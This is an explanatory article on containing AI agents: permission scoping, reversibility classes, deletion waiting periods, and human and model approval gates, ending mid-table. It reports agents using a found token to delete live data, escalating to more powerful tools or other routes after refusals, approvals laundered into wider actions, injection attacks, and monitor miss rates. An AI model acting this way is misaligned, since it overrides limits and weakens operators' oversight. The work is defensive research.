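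Time limits on access help little when the harm can't be undone, because a leak or a deletion can take seconds. Parkinson and colleagues point out that their budget caps how much access an agent holds and for how long, but not the harm it can do in that time. They recommend either forbidding an agent to hold access whose misuse nobody could undo, or requiring approval for each use.

### Can software choose the permissions?

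People seldom set tight permissions by hand. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more access than they needed.

The available permissions are also often too coarse. To read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data service, an agent can use either of two minimal permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that one covers 286 operations and allows changes to data, while the other is read-only but covers 565 operations across more services, so neither is simply smaller. About 30% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, which connects programs to Microsoft's office services, also have no single smallest permission. For limiting accidental damage, the read-only permission is usually better, because reading too much rarely destroys anything.

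Letting an agent choose how powerful a tool to use is risky. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested 11 models that could choose between weaker and stronger tools. The best models picked an unnecessarily powerful tool less than 10% of the time, but six of the 11 did so more than 30% of the time. Many agents switched to a more powerful tool after a weaker one failed. The PocketOS agent did something similar when it looked for another key.

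Several systems therefore set permissions automatically for each task and enforce them outside the agent. One of them, *Progent* (2025), uses rules that limit which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. In one set of tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% without making the agent noticeably less useful. In another, where a language model wrote the rules, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Filtering by tool name alone worked less well because it either blocked a useful tool or allowed everything the tool could do.

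Attack tests show only whether a system blocked the attacks that somebody tried. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measured the access that remained open. They took 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, generated calls that each task didn't need, and tested whether five permission systems would allow each call.

The score is the share of unneeded calls that a system allows, weighted by potential harm. A reversible call that affects only the user counts 1, and a reversible one that affects somebody else counts 3. An irreversible call counts 9 if it affects only the user, and 27 if it affects other people or money. These were the results when Anthropic's Sonnet 5 made the permission decisions:

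| System | How it decides | Unneeded access left open | Needed calls allowed | Change in tasks completed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | A model judges each call | 8.1% | 96% | −11.3 |
| CaMeL | Tracks where data came from | 9.0% | 70% | −21.6 |
| Progent | Writes rules for each task and updates them | 10.3% | 90% | 0.0 |
| AC4A | Writes rules once per task | 11.1% | 72% | −35.1 |
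| Claude Code's Auto mode | A model judges each call | 30.1% | Not measured | −3.4 |
| *Comparison:* a correct list of tool names | Allows any use of those tools | 35.5% | 100% | Not measured |
| *Comparison:* a list written from the known solution | Allows only the exact details needed | 0.2% | 91% | Not measured |

All five systems left less access open than a correct list of tool names, though Auto mode left only slightly less. The differences among the first four are within the margin of error.

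Limited permissions can still let a wrong value through. In one banking task, the agent had to raise a rent payment to 1,200. Progent correctly allowed this, but it would also have allowed the agent to set the rent to zero or 12,000. An accidental extra digit would have passed, even though the agent was using the right tool on the right payment.

Progent updates its rules as the agent works. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that text planted by an attacker might cause these updates to loosen the rules. On Sharma and colleagues' ordinary tasks, the updates tightened the rules. The share of unneeded access left open was 10.3% with the updates and 16.1% without them.

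### Does tight scoping make agents less useful?

Limited permissions often stop an agent from finishing its task. People use agents partly because they can't predict every step of a job, so a permission list written in advance will sometimes leave out something the agent needs. One refusal can end a ten-step task. In the *Ajar* tests, AC4A cut the share of tasks completed from 85.6% to 50.5%.

Systems that block attacks well also refuse some legitimate requests. The system in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reduced the success rate of attacks from 98.3% to 7.7% but wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions. Users who meet too many refusals may switch the limits off. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misbehaving agents, which found that users often had to choose between unrestricted access to files and constant requests for approval.

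How much permissions hinder an agent seems to depend more on how well they fit the task than on how tight they are. Progent left about as much access open as AC4A without reducing the number of completed tasks. The list written from the known solution was far tighter than either and still allowed 91% of needed calls. Nobody has such a list in advance for real work, but it shows that a tight limit can still allow most of what an agent needs.

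Containment can also let an agent work more freely, because an agent that can't reach anything valuable needs less supervision. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gives the example of Codex CLI, which can run without asking for approval because a sandbox limits the possible damage.

The more an agent could destroy, the more inconvenience is worth accepting to limit it. A programmer working on a disposable copy of some code would probably be annoyed enough by an 11% refusal rate to remove the limits, and that might be reasonable. The same rate would be well worth accepting for an agent that can change a country's payment system, as long as a person can quickly take over the actions it wrongly refuses.

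## Can an action be made reversible before it is taken?

An action can often be made reversible if someone builds an undo into the tool or reorders the work before the agent starts. This is fairly easy for files and databases, but much harder for messages to outsiders, settled payments and physical damage. Designers first need to know which actions need this protection, and the existing labels are not very reliable.

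### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes by what it would take to restore the earlier state, and suggest how freely an agent should act in each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Reading a file | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved copy | Editing a private file that has a version history | Act, then tell someone |
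| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that leaves an acceptable result | Creating a database table, which a later command can drop | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from another person or organisation, or an effort with no clear limit | Changing who has access to a system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Sending a document to an outsider | Never act alone |

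R1 requires the three conditions for exact restoration given earlier: a full record, the authority to use it, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. An agent's edit to a price list is R1 if the system saved the old list, the agent may write to the file, and only colleagues have opened it. If only an administrator at another company can restore the file, the edit is R3. If the edit publishes the new prices to customers, it is R4, because customers will still have seen those prices after the old list is restored.

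A tool call takes the class of its worst effect, and a call to an unknown tool counts as R4. The details of a call can lower its class only if they show that the call is harmless. A database command that starts with "SELECT" usually just reads data, but it may also run a function that changes something, so that word alone isn't enough to lower the class.

An operator can also lower an action's class by saving the current state first. The software must confirm that the copy exists before the action goes ahead, and if it can't, the original class applies. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a disclosure.

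The classes describe what happens when a call works as requested, so they don't cover malfunctioning tools. This limit is reasonable for agents because in most of the accidents described earlier, the tool did what the agent asked.

### How reliable are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to draft a registry of 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers. They classed 333 of the tools (62%) as R0, meaning that they change nothing. Of the other 203, 115 are R4 and only 31 are R1. These figures count tools rather than calls, so they don't show how often agents take irreversible actions.

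Many tools already carry safety labels from their makers. The Model Context Protocol has four: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. It has no label for whether the effect can be undone. The protocol uses "destructive" to mean the opposite of "additive", so a tool that posts public messages could correctly be labeled non-destructive, even though nobody can take back a message that people have read. Programs are supposed to assume the worst when a label is missing, but they vary in how strictly they do so.

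Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that deals with the outside world became R4. The rest became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. No combination of labels gives R2, because the labels don't cover compensation.

The makers' labels and the registry could be compared for 481 tools. They agreed on 363 and differed on 118, or about a quarter. The labels were more cautious than the registry for 85 of the 118 and less cautious for 33.

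If an agent must ask before any action rated R2 or higher, using the labels instead of the registry would change whether it has to ask for 61 tools. It would have to ask for 41 of them only under the labels, and for the other 20 only under the registry. Ten of those 20 are labelled read-only but rated R4 in the registry. The comparison can't show which classification is right.

Sufi also reviewed 150 of the registry's tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of those ratings (51%) matched the registry's, while 67 were higher and six were lower.

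The 51% measures agreement rather than accuracy, because nobody has an independent set of correct answers to compare either side with. Sufi helped to write the paper, and for 139 of the ratings he approved suggestions from an AI system in batches. The sample also overrepresented R1 and R2 tools. It included all of them, though together they make up only 9% of the registry, and much of the disagreement was about them. Sufi agreed with 28 of 34 ratings in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but with only one of 31 in R1. If he agreed at the same rates within each category across the whole registry, the overall match would be about 74%.

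The R1 result is the most worrying, because R1 is the highest class in which an agent may change something before telling anyone. Sufi moved 30 of the 31 tools to a higher class. The disagreements were partly about whether outsiders might see a change and who can reverse it, both of which depend on the workplace. An operator should therefore test undoing a tool's changes in its own systems before letting an agent rely on the tool's R1 label.

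### Measuring a whole task

Zhai and colleagues use four classes. An action changes nothing ("idempotent", in their usage), has an exact inverse ("reversible"), has an acceptable substitute for one ("compensable"), or has neither ("irreversible"). They then give each task a reversibility ratio:

**ρ = (tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse) / (all tools available for the task)**

If an agent planning an event has 12 such tools out of 16, its ratio is 0.75. The ratio is known before the agent starts, so an operator could use it to compare sets of tools for the same job.

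To test it, Zhai and colleagues had an agent plan events, arrange travel and publish reports with simulated tools. The user changed the instructions just after the agent had done something it couldn't exactly undo, such as sending a proposal. The agent undid or compensated for whatever conflicted with the new instructions, then continued the task. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared them with the results of an agent that knew the final instructions from the start.

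| Reversibility ratio | Agent told midway | Agent told at the start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.70 | 3.89 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 3.06 | 3.83 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 2.84 | 3.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 2.92 | 3.36 | 0.44 |

When the agent could reverse everything, the late change hurt its performance only slightly. When it couldn't, the drop was considerably larger. But the gap didn't keep growing as the ratio fell, so these results don't support using the ratio as a precise measure of difficulty.

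The ratio has a more serious weakness as a measure of danger, because it counts every tool equally. An agent with 19 tools for reading files and one for wiping the company's database has a ratio of 0.95. Removing the database-wiping tool would raise the ratio by only 0.05 but remove nearly all the risk.

### Searching for a way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks whether an agent's proposed action could be undone in its current situation. Someone first lists, for every tool that changes data, which other tools could reverse it and under what conditions. When the agent proposes a tool call, the software searches this list for a sequence of actions that would undo it.

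Each step in the sequence gets a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores w, the author's confidence in the entry. A compensating action scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss represents something like a cancellation fee. If w is 0.95, a loss of 0.10 gives a score of 0.855, and a loss of 0.20 gives 0.76. An action that permanently uses something up, or sends something outside the system, scores 0.

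The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the software blocks any call that scores below 0.80. Taking the minimum makes sense because a single impossible step prevents the sequence from being completed. However, the software doesn't run the sequence, so a high score is reliable only if the entries are correct.

The three schemes fit together roughly as follows:

| After the action | Waghmare and Sufi | Zhai and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
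|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | R0 | Idempotent | Not scored |
| The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | R1 | Reversible | The author's confidence, often close to 1 |
| A further action gives an acceptable result | R2 | Compensable | Reduced by the expected loss |
| Recovery needs outside help | R3 | No separate class | No separate class |
| Nobody can recover the earlier state | R4 | Irreversible | 0 |

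The three schemes disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues count it as compensable, while the other two put a message to an outsider at the irreversible end. Treating email as irreversible is safer for confidential information, but treating it as compensable is probably more useful for routine messages such as meeting times.

Kang and colleagues tested their search on simulated customer-service work for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They used six fairly small models, all much weaker than today's best. The search improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. The clearest gains were on the airline tasks, where four models' scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

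On the shop tasks, the software often did harm. It blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want, because it counted them as effects outside the system. The score of one model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

The search itself may not have caused the airline gains. The researchers also tested a version that accepted only exact inverses. The airline's tools have none, so this version refused almost every change, yet it raised one model's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full search. Refusing changes possibly helped because weak agents often make changes they shouldn't. The scores also measure completed tasks, not prevented harm.

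### Earlier work with simulated robots

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, worked on this problem before language-model agents existed. For example, a robot that knocks the object it is practicing with off the table can't continue until somebody puts it back.

A *learned reset policy* is a second set of behaviours that an agent learns for returning its surroundings to their starting state. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, also used it as a safety check. Before each action, the reset policy estimated how well it could recover afterwards. If the estimate was too low, the agent skipped the action and went back to the start. In a simulated task of pushing a puck, the agent eventually did as well as one trained normally, with half as many manual resets. The check was least reliable early in training, when the agent hadn't yet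 learned what it couldn't undo.

*Relative reachability* measures how much harder an action makes it to reach other possible states of the world, compared with doing nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed it in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) because a simple reversibility test penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. Their measure averages the loss of reachability over all possible states, so breaking more vases brings a larger penalty. The R0 to R4 classes have the same weakness as the simple test, because R4 covers both a stray public comment and a wiped database. Waghmare and Sufi therefore say that operators still need a separate measure of severity.

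Krakovna and colleagues found that penalising an agent for every irreversible change can lead it to prevent harmless ones. In one of their simulations, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes it off the belt. The agent loses this incentive if the penalty instead compares the result with what would have happened had it done nothing at that step. An office agent with a badly written rule could similarly block a colleague's legitimate deletion.

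### Saving what the undo needs

An undo often has to exist before the action, because the action destroys the information the undo needs. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, therefore build each tool in three parts. For a tool that deletes a database, they work like this:

1. **Prepare** copies the database's structure and all its rows to a temporary folder.
2. **Execute** deletes the database.
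3. **Reverse** is a ready-made script that rebuilds the database from the copy.

The main weakness is that the software clears the temporary folder holding the copy when the agent's session ends, so the copy can't help with a mistake that someone discovers the next morning. Lyu and colleagues designed the tools to resolve conflicts between agents working at the same time, and a short-lived copy is enough for that. An operator worried about mistakes should keep the copy for longer, in a place the agent can't change.

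Tools built this way don't have to make an agent less useful. On a system that at first offered only a command line, the software built a library of 25 such tools as the agents worked. The agents then completed 63 of 71 tasks, up from 45, in 20% less time. The improvement probably came mostly from clearer tools rather than the undo scripts, but the scripts evidently didn't cancel it out.

### Drafts, trial runs and staging copies

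Drafts separate the part of a job that anyone can correct from the part that nobody can. Suppose an agent sends invoices:

1. The agent writes an invoice and saves it in a drafts folder that only staff can open.
2. A separate program checks the amount and the recipient against the order.
3. That program sends the invoice, using a credential the agent doesn't have.

Until it is sent, a wrong invoice takes a minute to fix. If the agent also holds the sending credential, the separation between drafting and sending depends on the agent following instructions. The drafts also have to be private, because a draft in a document shared with the customer has already been disclosed.

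In a trial run, a tool reports what it would do without doing it. An agent about to delete temporary files might get back a list of 412 files, and a check could stop the deletion if the list included anything outside the temporary folder. The real run should then use that exact list, because if it searches again, it may delete a file that somebody saved in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi tried the preview mode of a file-editing tool twice, and the file was unchanged both times. A call in preview mode can count as R0, though the tool can change files when that mode is off.

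A staging copy is a separate version of a system where an agent can work without affecting the live one. Somebody tests the result and then applies it to the live system. The copy protects the live system only if the agent can't also reach the live system. The PocketOS agent was working in a staging environment when it found a token that would let it delete live data.

Many live systems are also hard to copy usefully. Lyu and colleagues give the examples of production databases, outside services and running clusters, which are groups of computers that work as one system. A copied customer database is out of date as soon as the next order arrives, so the copy can't simply replace the live version a day later. Copies of program code are easier to merge, but the usual method compares only lines of text, so two changes that look compatible can still produce a program that doesn't run.

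### One deletion with a waiting period

A waiting period hides data immediately and erases it later. Suppose an agent mistakenly deletes a folder of supplier contracts on 1 March, and the company uses a 30-day wait:

1. The tool moves the folder to a holding area that the agent can't change and sets 31 March as the date for erasing it.
2. The folder disappears from everyone's normal view at once, so anyone who needs a contract will find it missing.
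3. The tool tells the folder's owner what the agent deleted and when the contracts will be gone for good.
4. On 12 March a buyer looks for a contract, can't find it and asks an administrator, who restores the folder in a few minutes.

If nobody complains, a scheduled program erases the folder on 31 March. From then on the mistake is irreversible, unless a separate backup exists.

The right length for the wait therefore depends on how often people use the data. Suppose that people open a folder at random times, that the first person to miss it reports the loss, and that the owner ignores the notice. If people open the folder every m days on average, the chance that nobody looks for it during a wait of w days is e^(−w/m):

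| How often people open the folder, on average | 2-day wait | 30-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 14% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Every week | 75% | 1% | Almost 0% |
| Every 30 days | 94% | 37% | 5% |
| Every year | 99% | 92% | 78% |

A two-day wait before a deletion becomes permanent, like the 48 hours Railway now allows, protects a live database well because customers complain within minutes. It does very little for old tax records, since nobody may notice they are missing in that time. For those, notifying the owner matters more than the length of the wait.

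Waiting periods, even long ones, can also fail because nobody knows they are running. UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, lost a private cloud at Google after Google operators left one field blank when setting it up. According to Google Cloud, an internal tool then gave the system a fixed term of one year, a default that nobody knew about at the time, and the system was deleted automatically when the term ended. UniSuper got no warning because Google sent warnings only for deletions that customers had requested.

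Another common failure is leaving a way to bypass the waiting period before a deletion becomes permanent. In April 2022, a script at Atlassian, which makes software for teams, was meant to remove an old app from customers' sites but deleted the entire sites. The script could either mark something for deletion, which people could reverse, or delete it permanently. According to iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*, staff ran it with the wrong list and in the wrong mode. TechRadar reported that the permanent mode existed because the company sometimes has to erase data to comply with legal or similar requirements.

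The script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes. Atlassian found that the deletion system accepted the identifier of either an app or a whole site, and didn't warn which one it would delete. Colleagues had reviewed the script but hadn't checked what the identifiers referred to. A trial run that listed "883 complete customer sites" would probably have exposed the mistake if somebody had read the output.

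Atlassian had backups. Stephen (2022), posting for the company, announced on 18 April, 13 days after the deletion, that it had restored every affected customer. A working waiting period should have made recovery much faster, since the sites would still have been in place. Atlassian (2022) later committed to using recoverable deletion across all its systems, with a tested plan for reversing it. By November, Atlassian (2022) had also reduced the number of services that could delete anything. No AI agent was involved, but one running the same script could make the same mistake.

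A waiting period for deletions also doesn't protect against overwriting. If an agent saves an empty file over a contract, nothing goes to the holding area because nothing was deleted. Version history solves this by keeping the earlier contract. A system with a wrong goal could still suppress the notices or wait until the period ends.

### Leaving the irreversible step until last

Operators can reduce risk without changing any tools by having the agent do reversible work first and commit later. In Zhai and colleagues' event-planning task, the agent spends its first eight steps on searches and drafts. It sends a proposal at step nine, and the payments come later. If the user notices a wrong date during the first eight steps, it is easy to fix.

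Zhai and colleagues measured this effect by changing when the user's correction arrived, using a simulated model. They compared an agent that kept as much of its work as it could with one that started again:

| When the correction arrived | Steps discarded, keeping what still fits | Steps discarded, starting again |
|---|---|---|
| Before any hard-to-undo action | 0 | 0 |
| Just after the first one | 0.49 | 5.33 |
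| About 90% of the way through | 1.28 | 6.67 |
| After all of them | 2.10 | 7.67 |

By the last stage, even starting again couldn't fully repair the result, because the emails and payments had already gone out.

Lyu and colleagues apply the same idea to groups of agents. Their software puts the agents in a fixed order but lets them work at the same time, because it can reverse most of their actions if they conflict. It delays external emails and payments until every agent earlier in the order has finished. Only those actions wait, so the group keeps most of the speed of working in parallel.

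An agent can't always finish its drafts before taking a step that is hard to undo. A traveller may have to buy a flight before the hotel will confirm a room, and a cheap fare may disappear while the agent is still drafting.

### What the protection costs

The main drawbacks of making actions reversible are extra storage and delay. A company that deletes 2 terabytes a day and keeps the deleted data for 30 days needs 60 terabytes of extra storage, which is usually affordable. But copying a large database before every small change is prohibitive, according to Lyu and colleagues. Their software instead saves only the results of earlier readings for some kinds of data and relies on the undo scripts for others.

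Keeping deleted data can also cause harm. If a customer asks a company to erase their medical details, a 90-day wait before erasure gives thieves more time to steal them. A shorter wait or an encrypted holding area would reduce that risk, but some conflict between recovery and privacy will remain.

Delaying an invoice is rarely a problem, but delaying a fraud alert could defeat its purpose, so urgent actions need a shorter hold or none.

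### What nobody can redesign

Designers can delay a disclosure but can't make it reversible. They can only act before it happens, by leaving a confidential file in an unsent draft or by giving the agent a copy without the sensitive parts.

Payments are usually easier to reverse before they settle. A shop can reserve money on a customer's card and take it a day later, and releasing the reservation is easy. Once a transfer has settled, the payer usually needs the recipient's cooperation to get the money back, so money sent by mistake to a dishonest recipient may be lost.

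Physical effects are often the hardest to reverse. A robot can't restore a dropped glass from a backup, though its operators can rehearse the movement in a simulation first. Sometimes the task itself requires an irreversible effect. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A rule against irreversible actions would stop the agent from cooking. The remaining options are to limit how many eggs it can break at once or to have someone approve the recipe first.

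## Does asking for confirmation stop the worst actions?

Asking for confirmation stops some of the worst actions, but people who are busy with other work approve most of the dangerous requests they see. A second AI model catches far more of the obvious cases, though it can miss harm that isn't visible in the text of a command. Confirmation seems to work best when requests are rare and show the reviewer what the action would do.

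### One request, step by step

Suppose an agent is trying to cut a company's cloud bill and finds a server that looks idle.

1. The agent proposes a tool call that deletes server 4471.
2. The program that runs the agent checks whether the call needs approval. Here a rule covers all deletions, so it does.
3. The program holds the call and shows a reviewer a description, such as "Delete server 4471?"
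4. The reviewer approves or refuses.
5. The program runs an approved call. After a refusal, it tells the model, which can then try something else.

Some systems let the agent decide whether to ask for confirmation. *SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, suggests that this is unreliable. In one set of runs with DeepSeek models, the agent always received the page with the evidence of harm before it had to decide, but it still confirmed the harmful action in between 39% and 87% of those runs.

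An accurate description can still tell the reviewer very little. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Of the 290 misuse reports reviewed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. At PocketOS, a prompt showing the agent's request would probably have included the storage volume's ID but nothing to indicate that the volume held live data.

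A harmless-looking request can also complete a harmful plan. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and some steps later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right. The reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

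The target may change between approval and execution. After a reviewer approves the deletion of server 4471, for example, a colleague may move the company's website onto it. The program should check the server again just before deleting it, and ask again if anything important has changed. Such checks are imperfect. Rashidi describes an experiment in which three countermeasures together reduced the share of runs with this kind of fault only from 12% to 8%.

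An approved command can also do more than its text suggests. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) tested a command that saves a set of changes to a code project. Wang planted a script in the project that automatically added every changed file to the set, which is a common arrangement. In nine of 20 runs, the approved command also saved a scratch file that the approval didn't cover. Because the script was planted, this isn't an estimate of how often it happens in practice. Wang also built a digital token that ties an approval to one agent, one session and one exact command. The token stopped a different agent from reusing the approval, but it couldn't reliably keep the scratch file out, because the command that ran was exactly the one approved.

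Even refusing an action may not prevent it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for other routes after a refusal.

### How well do people review?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most requests are harmless, so these figures don't prove that people are careless.

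The later post also reports better evidence from an experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

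Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue explains only part of the problem, and showing them fewer prompts wouldn't have been enough to make them good reviewers. They may have been less careful than people working on their own projects, because they had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it used the result to promote its own automated reviewer.

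People do better when problems are common and the prompt is informative. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
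| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information helped, but reviewing took about twice as long. The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, and they would probably do worse in ordinary work, where harmful requests are rare.

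An agent that misleads its user is even harder to catch. In an experiment in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that attackers had turned their agent against them.

High stakes alone don't seem to make developers review an agent's actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of *action* without close review. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions this way more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. These findings are based on self-reports.

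### The arithmetic of attention

If bad actions are rare, even a careful reviewer will approve nearly everything. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests each working day, or 50,000 a year, and one request in 10,000 would be disastrous. That makes five disastrous requests a year. The number that get through is:

**disasters approved = N × p × m**

N is the number of requests, p is the share that are disastrous, and m is the share of those that the reviewer misses. The table compares three reviewers, assuming that the middle one never refuses a harmless request:

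| Reviewer | Disastrous requests caught | Harmless requests refused | All requests approved | Disasters approved per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5 |
| Catches as many as the paid testers | 13.6% | 0% | Almost 100% | 4.3 |
| Very careful | 90% | 1% | 99% | 0.5 |

The careful reviewer lets through 0.5 disasters a year and the middle reviewer lets through 4.3, yet their approval rates differ by only about one percentage point.

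The careful reviewer also gets little encouragement, because only four or five of roughly 504 refusals a year stop a disaster, and the rest hold up legitimate work. An average of one disaster every two years may be tolerable if each is a local loss with a good backup, but not if it is a catastrophe. To reduce that to one per century, the reviewer would have to catch 99.8% of the disastrous actions. Removing the agent's access to the most dangerous actions, which lowers p, is usually more realistic.

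More prompts can also raise m. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system asked about all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it asked about only 64% of them, 42% did. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows that asking too often could backfire but can't establish how many prompts are too many.

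### Rules and second models as reviewers

A fixed rule, such as "refuse any refund over $500", produces the same result every time and takes almost no compute. It works well when the danger is visible in the call itself, such as in the amount or the recipient.

A reviewer who reads only the command often can't tell whether it is dangerous. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which normally deletes files a program can regenerate. What it deletes depends on a settings file, so in another project the same command could erase the source code and its history.

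A second model can weigh the request against what the user asked for. Claude Code's auto mode, the best-documented example, works like this:

1. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review.
2. A second model makes a quick check of everything else. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous.
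3. If the quick check flags a call, the model reasons about it more carefully and makes a final decision.
4. A blocked call goes back to the agent with a reason. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program asks a person.

By November 2026 this was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Its measured reliability depends heavily on the test. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which also worked with the safety company Apollo Research on artificial attacks. The least favourable result comes from *Measuring the permission gate* (2026), a stress test by Ji, Li and colleagues. Machine Heart summarises it in *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

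| Test of auto mode | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Missed 5.7% |
| The 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester experiment | Missed 11% |
| Apollo's artificial attacks | Missed 12%, then 7% after improvements |
| Ji and colleagues' 128 ambiguous scenarios | Missed 81% |

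The rows aren't directly comparable because these tests used different versions and different kinds of danger. Ji and colleagues made their requests ambiguous on purpose, and many of the risky actions were file edits that never reached the second model. Their result is a good guide to where the system is weak, but not to everyday use.

Anthropic examined misses among the 52 real actions and found that in most of them, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

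Adding an ordinary human reviewer to auto mode may not help much. In the tester experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The testers did even worse on the commands auto mode missed than on the rest, possibly because the missed commands were harder to recognise as dangerous.

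Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Wu and colleagues address hidden effects by running each command in a sandbox first. A second model then reads a short report of what changed, and the system either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. They tested this on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Replacing auto mode's reviewer with theirs reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%.

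The report also reduced false alarms. Each dangerous task had a harmless twin with an identical command. In Wu and colleagues' own test system, the reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the twins without the report and 1.0% with it. But the method can't safely test an action that affects anything outside the sandbox. An email sent during the test would really go out, so the sandbox has to block outside connections, and the reviewing model sees only that the agent tried to make one.

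### Asking only about irreversible actions

Asking only about irreversible actions saves attention, but any dangerous action that the system wrongly labels as reversible runs with no review at all. Take the same five disastrous requests a year, and suppose that all five are irreversible. The table shows how many would get through:

| Share of the reviewed disasters that the reviewer catches | Labels are all correct | Labels miss one disaster in five | Labels miss half |
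|---|---|---|---|
| 17%, like the testers early in a session | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Asking about everything let through 4.3 disasters when the reviewer caught 13.6% of them. If fewer prompts raise the reviewer's catch rate only to 17%, a selective gate that fails to flag one disaster in five lets through just as many. Selective gates are therefore worthwhile mainly if they make reviewers much more attentive or if the labels are very good. The disagreements over reversibility labels described earlier are a reason to doubt that the labels are good enough.

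Waghmare and Sufi tested a gate based on their reversibility classes by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. They counted the points where different policies would have asked for approval. Of the runs, 1,209 were ordinary and 949 contained instructions planted by an attacker. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and they could link 29 of those successes to a particular action.

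| When the policy asks | Attack actions covered, out of 29 | Approval requests in the ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
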